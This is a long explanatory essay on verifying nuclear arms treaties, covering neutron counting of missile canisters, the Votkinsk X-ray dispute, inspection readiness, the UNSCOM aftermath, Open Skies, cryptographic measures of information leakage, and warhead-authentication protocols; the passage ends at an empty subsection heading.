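### Why missile inspectors counted neutrons

Negotiators mostly kept warhead inspections out of missile treaties. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains that warheads seemed unsuitable for direct monitoring because they were small, easy to hide and surrounded by secrecy. The treaties limited missiles, silos, submarines and bombers instead, and assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type. This protected warhead designs but left stored warheads outside any limit. According to the Council, some official American estimates of Russia's stockpile were uncertain by as much as 5,000 weapons in either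 direction.

In one case, counting missiles was not enough to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. Both travelled in sealed canisters, and the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

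The two governments agreed that inspectors could stand outside a canister and measure the fast neutrons coming from it. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and took reference measurements, which its Soviet escorts confirmed. Later teams compared each canister with these figures. The missile counted as lawful if the reading was within 50 percent of the reference; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Soviet escorts watched every measurement and kept their own record of the data.

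A margin of 50 percent was good enough because the inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. If the warheads were similar, three would give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one. The crude measurement also protected the host, because a neutron count reveals little about how a warhead works. An X-ray image, by contrast, can show the shape and position of the parts, and a gamma-ray detector that sorts radiation by energy can identify the materials.

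Physicists disagreed with governments about how much a gamma-ray measurement would reveal. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that they had pointed a portable detector at a missile launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. They thought they could probably have identified both from four metres away. They judged that such inspections reveal no detailed information about a warhead's design. But the detector records far more than inspectors need to confirm that an object is a warhead, and the host has to trust that nobody will find a use for the extra data.

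Neutron counting was also easier to fool. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, a technical study, concludes that a host can probably evade passive detection, which picks up only the radiation an object emits on its own. An inspector can defeat some tricks by firing radiation at the object and measuring what comes back, but this costs more, can be dangerous and may reveal sensitive information. The missile treaty had a cheaper safeguard. After measuring all the canisters at a base, the inspectors could pick one at random and have it opened, whatever the readings had been. At a base with nine missiles, this gave them an 11 percent chance of finding a single well-shielded fake, and a higher chance if there were several.

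### The same detector, with the question reversed

Under the later START and New START treaties, which limited long-range weapons, inspectors used the detector differently, to confirm that objects the host declared non-nuclear gave off no more neutrons than they should. An honest host revealed no warhead secrets, because the object being measured was not a warhead. But inspectors could not use this method to confirm that a declared warhead was genuine. The method also works better for plutonium than for weapons-grade uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

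The treaties specified the equipment in detail. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists one neutron detector, a weak radioactive source for calibrating it, a measuring tape, a calculator and two instruction manuals, one in English and one in Russian. Under START, the host could partly take the detector apart while the inspectors watched, and the inspectors could then test that it still worked. This let each side check for tampering by the other.

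Trust in inspection equipment was slow to rebuild whenever the equipment changed. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that Russian specialists examined a replacement detector for 30 days before approving it. The original dated from the 1980s, and the Americans maintaining it had been calling retired suppliers to find spare parts. Old, simple equipment has an advantage because both sides have had decades to understand it.

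*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the verification systems of the three missile treaties, despite these restrictions. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because successful cheating would not appear in the record and few states are known to have tried it. Russia later developed a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but the United States accused it publicly only in 2014, 13 years after the treaty's inspections had ended, so the case does not test the inspectors' instruments. No such inspections take place now. They stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and New START expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

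### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The 1987 treaty allowed one instrument that could show the inside of a missile, a huge X-ray machine called CargoScan. The Americans brought it to the Votkinsk factory in the Urals, which had made SS-20s and still made SS-25s, to examine every railcar that left carrying a missile. Up to 30 Americans lived at the factory gate, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. CargoScan was late, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" and that complicated instruments had caused delays.

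In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready. According to an official American history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected to storing images on magnetic tape and to the procedures for joint operation, and questioned the safety of the X-rays. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about the missile's solid fuel and the design details the machine might reveal.

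On March 1 a railcar came out with a missile inside. The Americans measured it by hand and asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to park the car in a building at the gate, where they watched it together for more than a week. Lifflander remembered the Soviet guards putting their rifles on the floor while the inspectors threw a football. The factory faced fines for late delivery.

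On March 9 Soviet officials announced that the car was leaving and that others would follow without scans. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested that this violated his government's rights. He had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened, which the treaty permitted. The inspectors counted three stages by flashlight, consistent with an SS-25 rather than a two-stage SS-20. Two more missiles left that day after a manual inspection but no scan.

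US Secretary of State James Baker complained to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the factory and agreed on technical changes, and the machine was in use by the end of March. The official history calls the Soviet action "extremely serious", while Lifflander says Washington classed it as an "ambiguity", not a violation. Both accounts can be right, since a government can be alarmed by an incident and still choose a mild label to save a treaty it values.

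The Soviet Union was willing to open a canister but not to allow an X-ray, because an X-ray could show the missile's interior and the tape could go to analysts in America. An inspector looking into an open canister with a flashlight saw only the outside of the missile, for a few minutes. That was enough to check what the treaty required, with less risk of revealing the missile's design. But opening canisters was slow and awkward, and hardly practical for every missile that left the factory.

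The Soviet Union accepted the machine within weeks once the two sides had changed how it worked, which suggests that its worry about magnetic tape was at least partly real. The objection might also have been partly a delaying tactic. The treaty gave the Americans a right to the image but did not settle every detail of how they would make and keep it.

### How hosts prepare for inspectors

American officials treat a visit by foreign inspectors as a matter for counter-intelligence, which means protecting secrets from spies. *Preparing Arms Control Treaty Inspection* (1998), a paper for the managers of sensitive sites, points out that extra fences, alarms and guards are useless against inspectors who have a legal right to enter. The Department of Defense set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program in 1990 to help such sites prepare. Its members included the CIA and the FBI, according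 to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999).

The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) sets out rules for the programme and puts the Pentagon's intelligence chief in charge of its security policy. The National Security Agency helps sites protect their information systems, and the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies intelligence and staff. Both agencies reportedly took part in the eavesdropping through UNSCOM, so they had some experience of using inspections to collect intelligence. Intelligence Community News' *DTRA posts RFP for security and counterintelligence operations support services*, a report on a government contract, also lists counter-intelligence escorts and debriefings as part of the work.

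The On-Site Inspection Agency's *Guide for Initial and Systematic Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) is a small booklet consisting mainly of questions for site commanders about routine inspections of declared sites. Under the guide, commanders should consider which areas inspectors must not photograph, which records cannot leave the site, and whether there is an alternative to taking samples. Staff should rehearse their opening briefing. After the inspectors leave, the commander should ask whether any protected information got out.

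One entry reads, "Who should not be interviewed? Disgruntled employee?" An unhappy employee might give away a secret, but might also be the person most willing to report a violation. Most of the preparations, such as a rehearsed briefing or a well-chosen route, protect lawful secrets but would help a cheating host just as well.

Good preparation can also reduce how much a host needs to hide. ClearanceJobs' *The Open Skies Treaty and How to Be Prepared for Unexpected Guests* (2019) describes staff throwing tarpaulins over classified projects before visitors arrived. It gives the example of a tank whose only secret is a small device on the turret. The company could lock the device in a safe overnight instead of putting up a costly building to hide the whole tank. If more sites did this, inspectors could see such equipment without learning its secrets.

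### The rules after UNSCOM

Managed access and restricted instruments limit what inspectors collect, but the UNSCOM scandal was mostly about who received the information afterwards. Springer reports that the UN panel of March 1999 asked for more UN employees among the inspectors and stressed that monitoring should serve only to carry out Security Council resolutions.

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had previously led the International Atomic Energy Agency, headed UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN employed and paid UNMOVIC's inspectors. Blix also insisted that governments get no secret information in return for the tips they gave inspectors.

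In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix said UNMOVIC had shown that an inspectorate could be effective and independent of intelligence agencies while still accepting their help. He said Iraq had never denied his teams access, whereas it had often turned UNSCOM away. He attributed part of the difference to manners, since he had told his staff they were not in Iraq to humiliate or provoke anyone. But an American army was gathering on Iraq's borders, which gave Saddam Hussein a much stronger reason to let inspectors in. Iraq also had no banned stockpiles left to protect.

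The one-way rule may have discouraged governments from sharing intelligence, because their agencies like to know what became of their tips and would get nothing back. Blix said that he received little intelligence at first and had to ask for more, although he did not blame the rule. By early 2003 he had plenty of suggested sites, but inspectors found something at only three of them, and none of it had to do with weapons of mass destruction.

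#### What the rules could enforce

When the UN employs inspectors directly, their governments can no longer pay, promote or recall them. But a UN contract cannot stop an inspector from talking to a former colleague at home, and the contracts of UNSCOM's borrowed experts did not stop this either. Direct employment can even make some leaks harder to stop, because UNSCOM found it much easier to send a borrowed inspector home than to dismiss someone on the UN payroll.

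The one-way rule had a similar gap. In February 2003 American U-2 aircraft began flying over Iraq for UNMOVIC, as they had for UNSCOM. Blix could refuse to share his own files, but he could not prevent the United States from seeing the pictures its aircraft took. A government that suggested a site could also learn something by noticing whether the inspectors went there.

The rule that monitoring should serve only the Security Council would have forbidden the antennas that American technicians allegedly hid in UNSCOM's camera relays. Such a rule gives an inspectorate grounds to complain once it finds a hidden device, but to find one it needs engineers who can examine every piece of borrowed equipment. Rules on staff and purpose are much better at preventing casual sharing by well-meaning people than at stopping an intelligence service that has decided to break them.

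### Spying without breaking the rules

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 controlled what the observing side could collect more tightly than most treaties. Members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with cameras that could not show details smaller than about 30 centimetres. The host received notice, could examine the aircraft beforehand and had its own officers on board. Other members could obtain copies of the pictures.

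The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. It accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Separately, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using images from its own flights over other members to support a plan for striking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons.

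Russia could do this without breaking any rule about cameras or routes, because a picture sharp enough to identify a tank also shows the layout of a power station. Advance notice of a flight gives the host time to cover a prototype with a tarpaulin, but ports and refineries are too large to cover.

Supporters of the treaty replied that the flights added little to what Russia could already see, because its own satellites photographed the same places and commercial companies sold images of about the same sharpness. However, an aircraft can fly below cloud and photograph a target from angles a satellite may not offer. The United States had less reason than its allies to let Russia learn even a little more, because American satellites already provided much of what the United States could learn from flying over Russia, while many of the allies had no satellites of their own.

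## How can leakage be defined and counted?

The Open Skies Treaty limited how sharp photographs could be, but not how much a member could learn from them. Cryptographers have exact definitions of what one party learns from another. They devised these for computers exchanging messages, but the definitions are also useful for designing inspections.

### Could the inspector have made it up?

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced by itself everything it saw, knowing only that the statement was true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, introduced the idea.

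In Alice and Bob's marble test, Bob saw ten pairs of buckets with matching numbers. Anyone who knew only that the bags were equal could forge this record by writing down each of ten random numbers twice.

The forgery differs from the real record only in Alice's final total. Her real total is a random number plus the 37 marbles in each bag. If she draws her random numbers evenly from 1 to 10,000, real totals run from 38 to 10,037 and forged ones from 1 to 10,000. So no test can tell real records from forged ones with an advantage of more than 37 in 10,000. With random numbers up to a million, this limit falls to 37 in a million.

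In the formal definition, V* stands for any strategy that a verifier could carry out in a reasonable time. For every V* there must be a program, the simulator, that never contacts the prover and also runs in a reasonable time. Whenever the statement is true, the following must hold:

what V* sees when it talks to the prover ≈ what the simulator produces

In perfect zero-knowledge, the two sides have exactly the same probabilities. In statistical zero-knowledge, they differ by a negligible amount, as the marble totals do when the random numbers are large enough. In computational zero-knowledge, they may differ more, but no practical test can detect the difference. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short, easily checked proof also has a computational zero-knowledge proof.

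### A verifier that breaks the rules

The definition of zero-knowledge covers every strategy the verifier might use, including those that break the agreed procedure. Some proofs meet only a weaker standard, honest-verifier zero-knowledge, which protects the prover only from a verifier that follows the rules.

Suppose a host wants to show that two of its submarine types sound different, without explaining how it tells them apart. The two states agree on one recording of each type. The inspecting state secretly picks one, distorts it and plays it, and the host names the type. If the types sounded alike, the host could only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million.

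An honest inspecting state learns nothing else, because it already knew which recording it had picked. A spying state could instead play a recording its navy had made of an unknown submarine at sea, and the host would identify the submarine for it.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found this weakness in a proof about graphs, which are diagrams of dots and connecting lines. The verifier scrambles one of two diagrams, and the prover says which one it was. Vasudevan explains in *Zero Knowledge* (2021) that a cheating verifier can submit a third diagram and learn whether it matches one of the two.

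The remedy is to make the verifier prove that it already knows the answer to its question. With the question, it sends many test pairs, each containing a scrambled copy of both diagrams in random order. The prover selects some pairs at random, and the verifier must show how it made them. For each remaining pair, the verifier must show that its question matches one of the two copies, without revealing which original that copy came from. A verifier that submitted a diagram from elsewhere will almost certainly fail, and the prover will then refuse to answer. A host should therefore control what inspectors may put into a test as well as what comes out.

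Asking all the questions at once can also weaken the guarantee. Goldreich and colleagues give another proof, which shows that two diagrams are the same apart from their labels. In each round, the prover sends a freshly scrambled copy, the verifier names one of the originals, and the prover shows how the copy matches it. The simulator guesses which original the verifier will name and tries again if it is wrong, so it needs two attempts per round on average. If the parties save time by running twenty rounds together, all twenty guesses must be right, which takes about a million attempts on average. With enough rounds, this simulator needs too many attempts to be useful, and the host no longer has a proof that the verifier learns nothing, though this doesn't prove that the verifier learns anything.

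### Counting in bits

Most inspections reveal something, so a host needs to know how much. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures leakage by the chance that an observer can guess a secret in one try:

leakage = log₂(chance of a right guess afterwards ÷ chance beforehand)

Under Smith's min-entropy measure, one bit of leakage means that the inspector's chance of guessing the secret in one try has doubled. If all values of the secret are equally likely and the secret fully determines the answer, an answer with k possible values leaks exactly log₂(k) bits. If some values of the secret are more likely than others, the answer can leak less but never more.

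Suppose a host keeps a missile in one of 256 shelters, and the inspecting state considers them all equally likely. A guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The host then truthfully says whether the missile is in shelters 1 to 128. This doubles the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 128, so the answer has leaked one bit. Asking the same question again adds nothing. But if each new question asks about half of the remaining shelters, the eighth answer overall leaves only one shelter.

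Asking whether the missile is in shelter 17 also leaks one bit by Smith's measure, because a guess is now right 2 times in 256 on average. Eight questions of this kind are far less revealing than eight halving questions:

| Eight questions | Possible outcomes | Leakage | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question each time | 2 | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| A different single shelter each time | 9 | 3.2 bits | 3.5% |
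| Half of the remaining shelters each time | 256 | 8 bits | 100% |

Eight yes-or-no answers could reveal one bit or the whole secret. If the inspecting state may choose its questions freely, the host has to assume the worst. A leakage budget must therefore specify who chooses the questions as well as how many they may ask. Fixing the list in advance helps only if the host works out what all the answers would reveal together, because eight fixed questions, one for each binary digit of the shelter's number, would still identify the shelter.

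Repeating a question reveals nothing new only if the answer is exact and the secret stays the same. If a device identifies the correct half of the shelters three times out of four, one run gives the inspecting state 75 percent confidence. Taking the majority of three independent runs raises that to 84 percent. If the host moves the missile every month, repeating the question each month can reveal information about a new secret.

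Smith's measure also counts information that the parties meant to share. In Smith's example, each voter in an election is equally likely to choose either of two candidates. With six voters, publishing the total raises the chance of guessing every individual vote from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64, which counts as 2.8 bits of leakage even though an election has to publish its total. An inspection's leakage budget should leave out the compliance answer, since the inspection is meant to reveal it, so the parties must first agree exactly what that answer is.

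### Why the choice of measure matters

Researchers used to measure leakage mostly with Shannon entropy, which averages uncertainty over all the possible values of a secret. Smith objects that the average can hide a serious risk. His example, scaled down to the 256 shelters, compares two devices. Device A prints the number of the shelter holding the missile if it is one of 32 particular shelters, and otherwise prints "elsewhere". Device B always prints which quarter of the shelters holds the missile.

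An observer of A can correctly guess which shelter holds the missile 13 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for B. Smith's measure reflects this difference, giving 5 bits of leakage for A and 2 for B. Shannon's measure ranks them the other way, with 1.2 bits for A and 2 for B. Smith's measure is therefore the better guide for a host that fears an attack on its one missile.

*Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) describes a flaw in the first attempt to count the knowledge a proof gives away. A prover that revealed its whole secret half the time and nothing otherwise was counted as giving away one bit, the same as a prover that answered only one yes-or-no question. Under the paper's preferred definition, a prover gives away at most k bits if the verifier could compute just as much with a helper that sent it at most k bits.

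Their measure takes computing power into account, which Smith's does not. Suppose both sides know a very large number, and the prover reveals the number's prime factors. In Shannon's theory this conveys no information, because the number already determines its factors. But a verifier that could not have found the factors itself learns a great deal. This matters to a host that has handed over encrypted records. An observer with unlimited computing power might already be able to read them, but the practical danger is a hint that helps a real intelligence service decrypt them.

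Goldreich and Petrank also give an example in which the verifier chooses a series of questions about a large number and gets a one-bit answer to each. Each answer reveals little, but the verifier can factor the number after about as many answers as the number has binary digits.

### When both sides can cheat

Sometimes the inspecting state also has a secret to protect. Suppose the host has a list of the shelters where it has declared missiles, and the inspecting state has a list of the shelters where its spies have seen them. Both states want to know whether the host has declared every missile the spies saw, but neither will show the other its list.

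Cryptographers can do this with a garbled circuit, a scrambled program that one side builds and the other runs without seeing the values inside. The weakness is that the builder can rig the program. Mohassel and Franklin (2006), in *Efficiency Tradeoffs for Malicious Two-Party Computation*, proposed a remedy, dual execution:

1. The host builds a scrambled program, and the inspecting state runs it.
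2. They swap roles and do the calculation again.
3. A separate secure test tells them only whether the two results match.
4. Each side accepts its result only if they do.

A spying state can still rig the program it builds, for example to give a wrong result only if the host has a missile in shelter 17. The spy then learns from a mismatch that the missile is there. Huang, Katz and Evans proved in *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols* that by cheating, a state can get the answer to at most one yes-or-no question about the other side's secret in each run, and that it cannot make an honest side accept a wrong result.

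The mismatch also exposes the cheater. If the host has one missile and the spy rigs each run to test half of the remaining shelters, each run has a 50 percent chance of exposing the spy. A host that ended the inspections at the first mismatch would lose about two bits on average.

A patient spy could test one shelter per run instead. After 64 runs it would have a one in four chance of having found the missile, and the host would notice the spying only in the run that found it. The host therefore needs a limit on the number of runs as well as an alarm, even if every run so far has gone well.

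Huang and colleagues suggest withholding the result until both sides pass the matching test, so that a cheater risks not getting it. They also point out that an attacker can probe the other side's secret by changing its own input, even in a protocol with full protection against cheating. For example, the inspecting state could invent a sighting at shelter 17 and see whether the host had declared a missile there.

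Hazay, Shelat and Venkitasubramaniam write in *Going Beyond Dual Execution* that the method takes roughly twice as much computation as a protocol that assumes both sides follow the rules. When Huang and colleagues published their work in 2012, protocols that fully protected against cheating were several orders of magnitude slower. Accepting one bit of leakage per run therefore made much larger calculations practical.

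### Spies who fear exposure

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) model an adversary that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, an assumption they consider realistic in politics and diplomacy. They define a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability p, the honest side must detect the cheating with probability at least ε × p.

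In their protocol, the builder of a scrambled program makes several copies, and the other side opens all but one to check them. Three copies, with a matching precaution for the inputs, give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give about 9/10.

A host could use random selection to check a foreign instrument for hidden recorders. The inspecting state delivers ten supposedly identical devices, and the host picks nine at random to take apart and uses the tenth. If one device contains a hidden recorder, the host has a 90 percent chance of opening that device. But if the host's engineers would recognise the recorder only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to 45 percent.

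Whether this deters a spying state depends on what it stands to gain and lose. In the following invented example, the secret is worth 10 to the spy:

| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed if an exposed spy keeps the secret | Penalty needed if an exposed spy learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 20 | More than 10 |
| 90% | More than 11.1 | More than 1.1 |

The last column corresponds to the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's definitions, under which a cheater learns nothing if the other side catches it. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. Taking devices apart before use meets the strict version, because any recorder the host finds has not yet recorded anything. Finding the alleged antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays would not have met it, because the antennas would already have intercepted signals.

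Iraq could do little to punish the United States for such spying. In a mutual agreement, the host can threaten to expel the inspectors and withdraw, but it would then lose its own inspections of the rival, so the spying state may doubt the threat.

The host also has to convince others that it has caught a spy. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies the lack of a way to do this as a drawback of the original covert model, and credits Asharov and Orlandi with a version that lets the honest side prove cheating to any third party. An inspecting state would find it harder to dismiss such a proof as propaganda, and a host would have more trouble getting others to believe a false accusation. This works for digital messages, but if the host produces a device with a hidden recorder, the inspecting state can claim that the host planted the recorder.

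In dual execution, a spy can learn at most one bit per run, though it may escape notice. In the covert model with a deterrence factor of 0.9, a spy willing to risk being caught may have a 10 percent chance of learning everything. A host whose survival depends on one secret would probably prefer dual execution, as long as it also limits the number of runs.

### What a leakage budget cannot capture

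The number of bits leaked does not measure how much harm the leak would do. An attacker could learn from one bit whether a radar is switched off tonight, but a million bits of canteen menus would be worthless. With a 256-bit encryption key, an attacker could unlock an archive of any size.

Two leaks of the same secret, with almost the same bit count, can be dangerous in different ways. Device A, which reveals the missile's shelter one time in eight, leaks 5.04 bits by Smith's measure. A device that always narrows the search to eight shelters leaks 5 bits. An attacker with eight bombs would prefer the second device, because the attacker could then hit all eight shelters. An attacker with one bomb might prefer device A and strike only if it revealed the shelter. Smith accepts that a single number cannot describe such a range of threats.

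The count also assumes that the parties know every possible output of the device. A lamp that shows red or green has two outputs and can leak one bit. If a rigged device can also switch the lamp on at any of 128 distinguishable moments, it has 256 possible outputs and can reveal the exact shelter. The host could insist that the lamp always light after exactly one minute, but only if it has realized that the timing can carry information.

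Mathematical proofs of secrecy have the same limitation. Goldreich and colleagues note that their model ignores the delay between messages, which a real verifier could measure, and Huang and colleagues leave out all side channels. In the marble example, Bob could find the number in the bags if he secretly weighed the last two buckets before Alice added her marbles. Protocols can also contain mistakes. Mohassel and Franklin found that Fairplay, an earlier system for joint calculations, let one side change the other's inputs without detection.

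No protocol can limit what the inspecting state works out by combining an answer with other information. Suppose satellites have narrowed a missile's location to two bases, and the host gives a perfect zero-knowledge proof that the missile is not at the first. The proof reveals only that this statement is true, but the inspecting state now knows that the missile is at the second base.

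## How can a nuclear warhead be checked without revealing its design?

In 1967 the United States used real weapons to test how well Soviet inspectors could tell a real bomb from a dummy, and what secrets they would learn while inspecting it. The United States had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000, with each country taking the material from warheads it destroyed under inspection.

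### Field Test 34

The test was part of a programme that the U.S. Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up in 1963 to try out arms control measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The agency's final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes how 40 weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes went through four weapons plants in mixed batches of 18. The 26 inspectors were American, nearly all serving officers, and worked in teams of two or four. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, noted every classified fact the teams were exposed to.

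One of the cruder fakes was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in its nose. A more elaborate one was a training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, rebuilt to resemble an advanced fission weapon. Its designers expected it to fool even inspectors who had X-rays.

| What inspectors could do | Classified facts exposed | Correct calls, real or fake | Value of the information to a foreign state |
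|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside | 34 | 53% | 9 |
| Also look through access doors and use a Geiger counter | 41 | 67% | 18 |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 60 | 71% | 27 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 112 | 80% | 97 |
| Watch and measure the complete disassembly (on paper only) | Not tested | 100% | 445 |

The percentages combine the field results with a later exercise in which weapons-laboratory staff judged the same objects from written data. Only the written exercise covered complete disassembly. The last column gives average scores from anonymous weapons experts.

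Inspectors who saw only the outside of the objects were practically guessing. The field teams judged correctly 48 percent of the time, but would have been right 56 percent of the time if they had called every object real. They recognised 3 percent of the fakes from the outside and 62 percent with X-rays.

The value of the exposed information also rose more and more steeply as accuracy improved, as in the invented bargaining example earlier. Adding the Geiger counter and a look through the doors improved accuracy by 14 percentage points and raised the value of the exposed information by about 9. Going from X-rays to complete disassembly improved accuracy by 20 points and raised the value by about 350.

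The value scores are only opinions, and a few experts raised the last average by scoring complete designs extremely high. American insiders also disagreed about what was sensitive. The experts ranked the location of radioactive material as the least useful kind of information, but U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff wrote in a memo to the commissioners, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), that even a Geiger counter had revealed "extremely sensitive weapon design information". Rival governments would presumably find it even harder to agree on how much a leak matters.

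Objects other than the weapons revealed many of the secrets. Empty shipping containers showed the dimensions of nuclear cores, and the length of an antenna showed the frequency of a radar fuze. One team picked up a speck of material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of it revealed classified information. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant, with masked weapons and blended uranium, could reduce the number of exposed facts from 34 to one. Inspectors there would still have had to guess which weapons were real.

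The inspectors did even worse in the laboratory, where they checked the purity and composition of the uranium and plutonium that the host was giving up. Plant staff tampered with 187 of the 504 analyses, and the inspectors caught seven. They caught most of those because equipment was faulty or staff made mistakes, as when a technician mentioned a replaced part within their hearing. A team of professional scientists caught none of the 12 tricks played on it. The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory, which would also let them run any other test on the host's material.

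The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had doubted from the start that the test was worthwhile. The US government had already decided that it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium was handed over. That was reasonable for a treaty about material, but it would not be enough for a treaty that limits warheads, because a host could hand over uranium from its stores and keep the weapons.

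### Who holds the box last?

With an information barrier, a machine collects the kind of sensitive information that inspectors saw in 1967, but shows today's inspectors only whether the object passes a test. An attribute test checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It needs no reference warhead, but a host country could pass it by presenting a can of plutonium instead of a warhead. A template test checks whether the object matches a particular reference warhead. This is harder to fool, but someone has to establish that the reference warhead is genuine.

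In both cases the inspecting state has to authenticate the machine and the host has to certify it, but whichever side holds it last could have altered it. They can't rule out tampering by looking inside. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a modern machine is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

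One remedy, mentioned earlier, is to choose at random among identical copies. In the version that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspecting state supplies n machines, the host takes all but two of them apart, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. The probability that two altered machines both survive is:

2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten machines, the formula gives about 2 percent. But it covers only tricks that require altering both surviving machines. A single machine with a hidden transmitter has a 20 percent chance of being one of the two survivors. The formula therefore greatly overstates the host's protection against spying, unless the host orders many more copies or also blocks radio signals.

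In 2007, Britain and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative, a joint project in which they tried to design an information barrier. Britain had nuclear weapons, and Norway had promised never to acquire them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build the bomb, so there were also legal reasons to prevent leaks. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The information barrier showed a green light if it detected the cobalt's gamma rays and a red one if it didn't.

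Joint design means that neither side has to work out how an unfamiliar machine operates, and both can agree in advance on what every part is for. But it can't show that the machine being used still matches the drawings, so the partners would still need seals, shared custody or random selection. The exercise also put no real warhead secrets at risk.

Another approach is to use electronics simple enough to inspect. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed building information barriers from computers of the 1980s, whose chips have far fewer and larger parts than modern ones. A chip made decades before anyone planned the inspection is also unlikely to have been rigged for it. Such a computer still runs software, which both sides would have to check too.

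### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston looked for a way to check a warhead without ever collecting secret design information. Their method, published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), is a physical version of the marble game described earlier.

A neutron source is placed on one side of the warhead and a row of detectors on the other. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the detector counts form a shadow picture of its interior. To keep that picture secret, the host exposes each detector to extra neutrons before the inspection, out of the inspectors' sight, to make up for the ones the warhead will block.

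Suppose that each of four detectors would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 300 | 500 | 100 |
| Added behind a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 | 900 |
| **Total, genuine** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Added behind a fake | 400 | 700 | 500 | 900 |
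| **Total, fake** | **1,100** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The inspectors see only the totals. A genuine warhead gives a total of 1,000 at every detector, which they could have predicted before the test. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detector 1, so the total there exceeds 1,000 and the inspectors can tell it is a fake.

#### Why the noise has to match

Neutrons arrive at random, so a detector that should count 1,000 will usually be off by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host isn't careful, the size of these errors can reveal the warhead's image even though the average count is the same across the detectors.

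If the host could put exactly 700 counts into detector 1 and exactly 100 into detector 4, the only randomness would come from the neutrons passing through the warhead. The count in detector 1 would vary by about 17, the square root of 300, and the count in detector 4 by 30, the square root of 900. After enough tests, the inspectors could square these variations and recover the secret picture.

The host avoids this by preloading the detectors with real neutrons, so that the preload varies randomly too. The variances then add up to 1,000 at every detector, for example 700 + 300 at detector 1 and 100 + 900 at detector 4. Every total therefore has a standard deviation of about 32, and neither the totals nor their scatter contains any information about the warhead.

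A smaller leak can remain because the host has to measure a warhead to work out the right preloads, and an error in that measurement will recur in every preload based on it. If the inspectors checked many warheads, they could average away the other noise and see the error. The host can make the error as small as it likes by taking more images beforehand.

#### Stopping a matching fake

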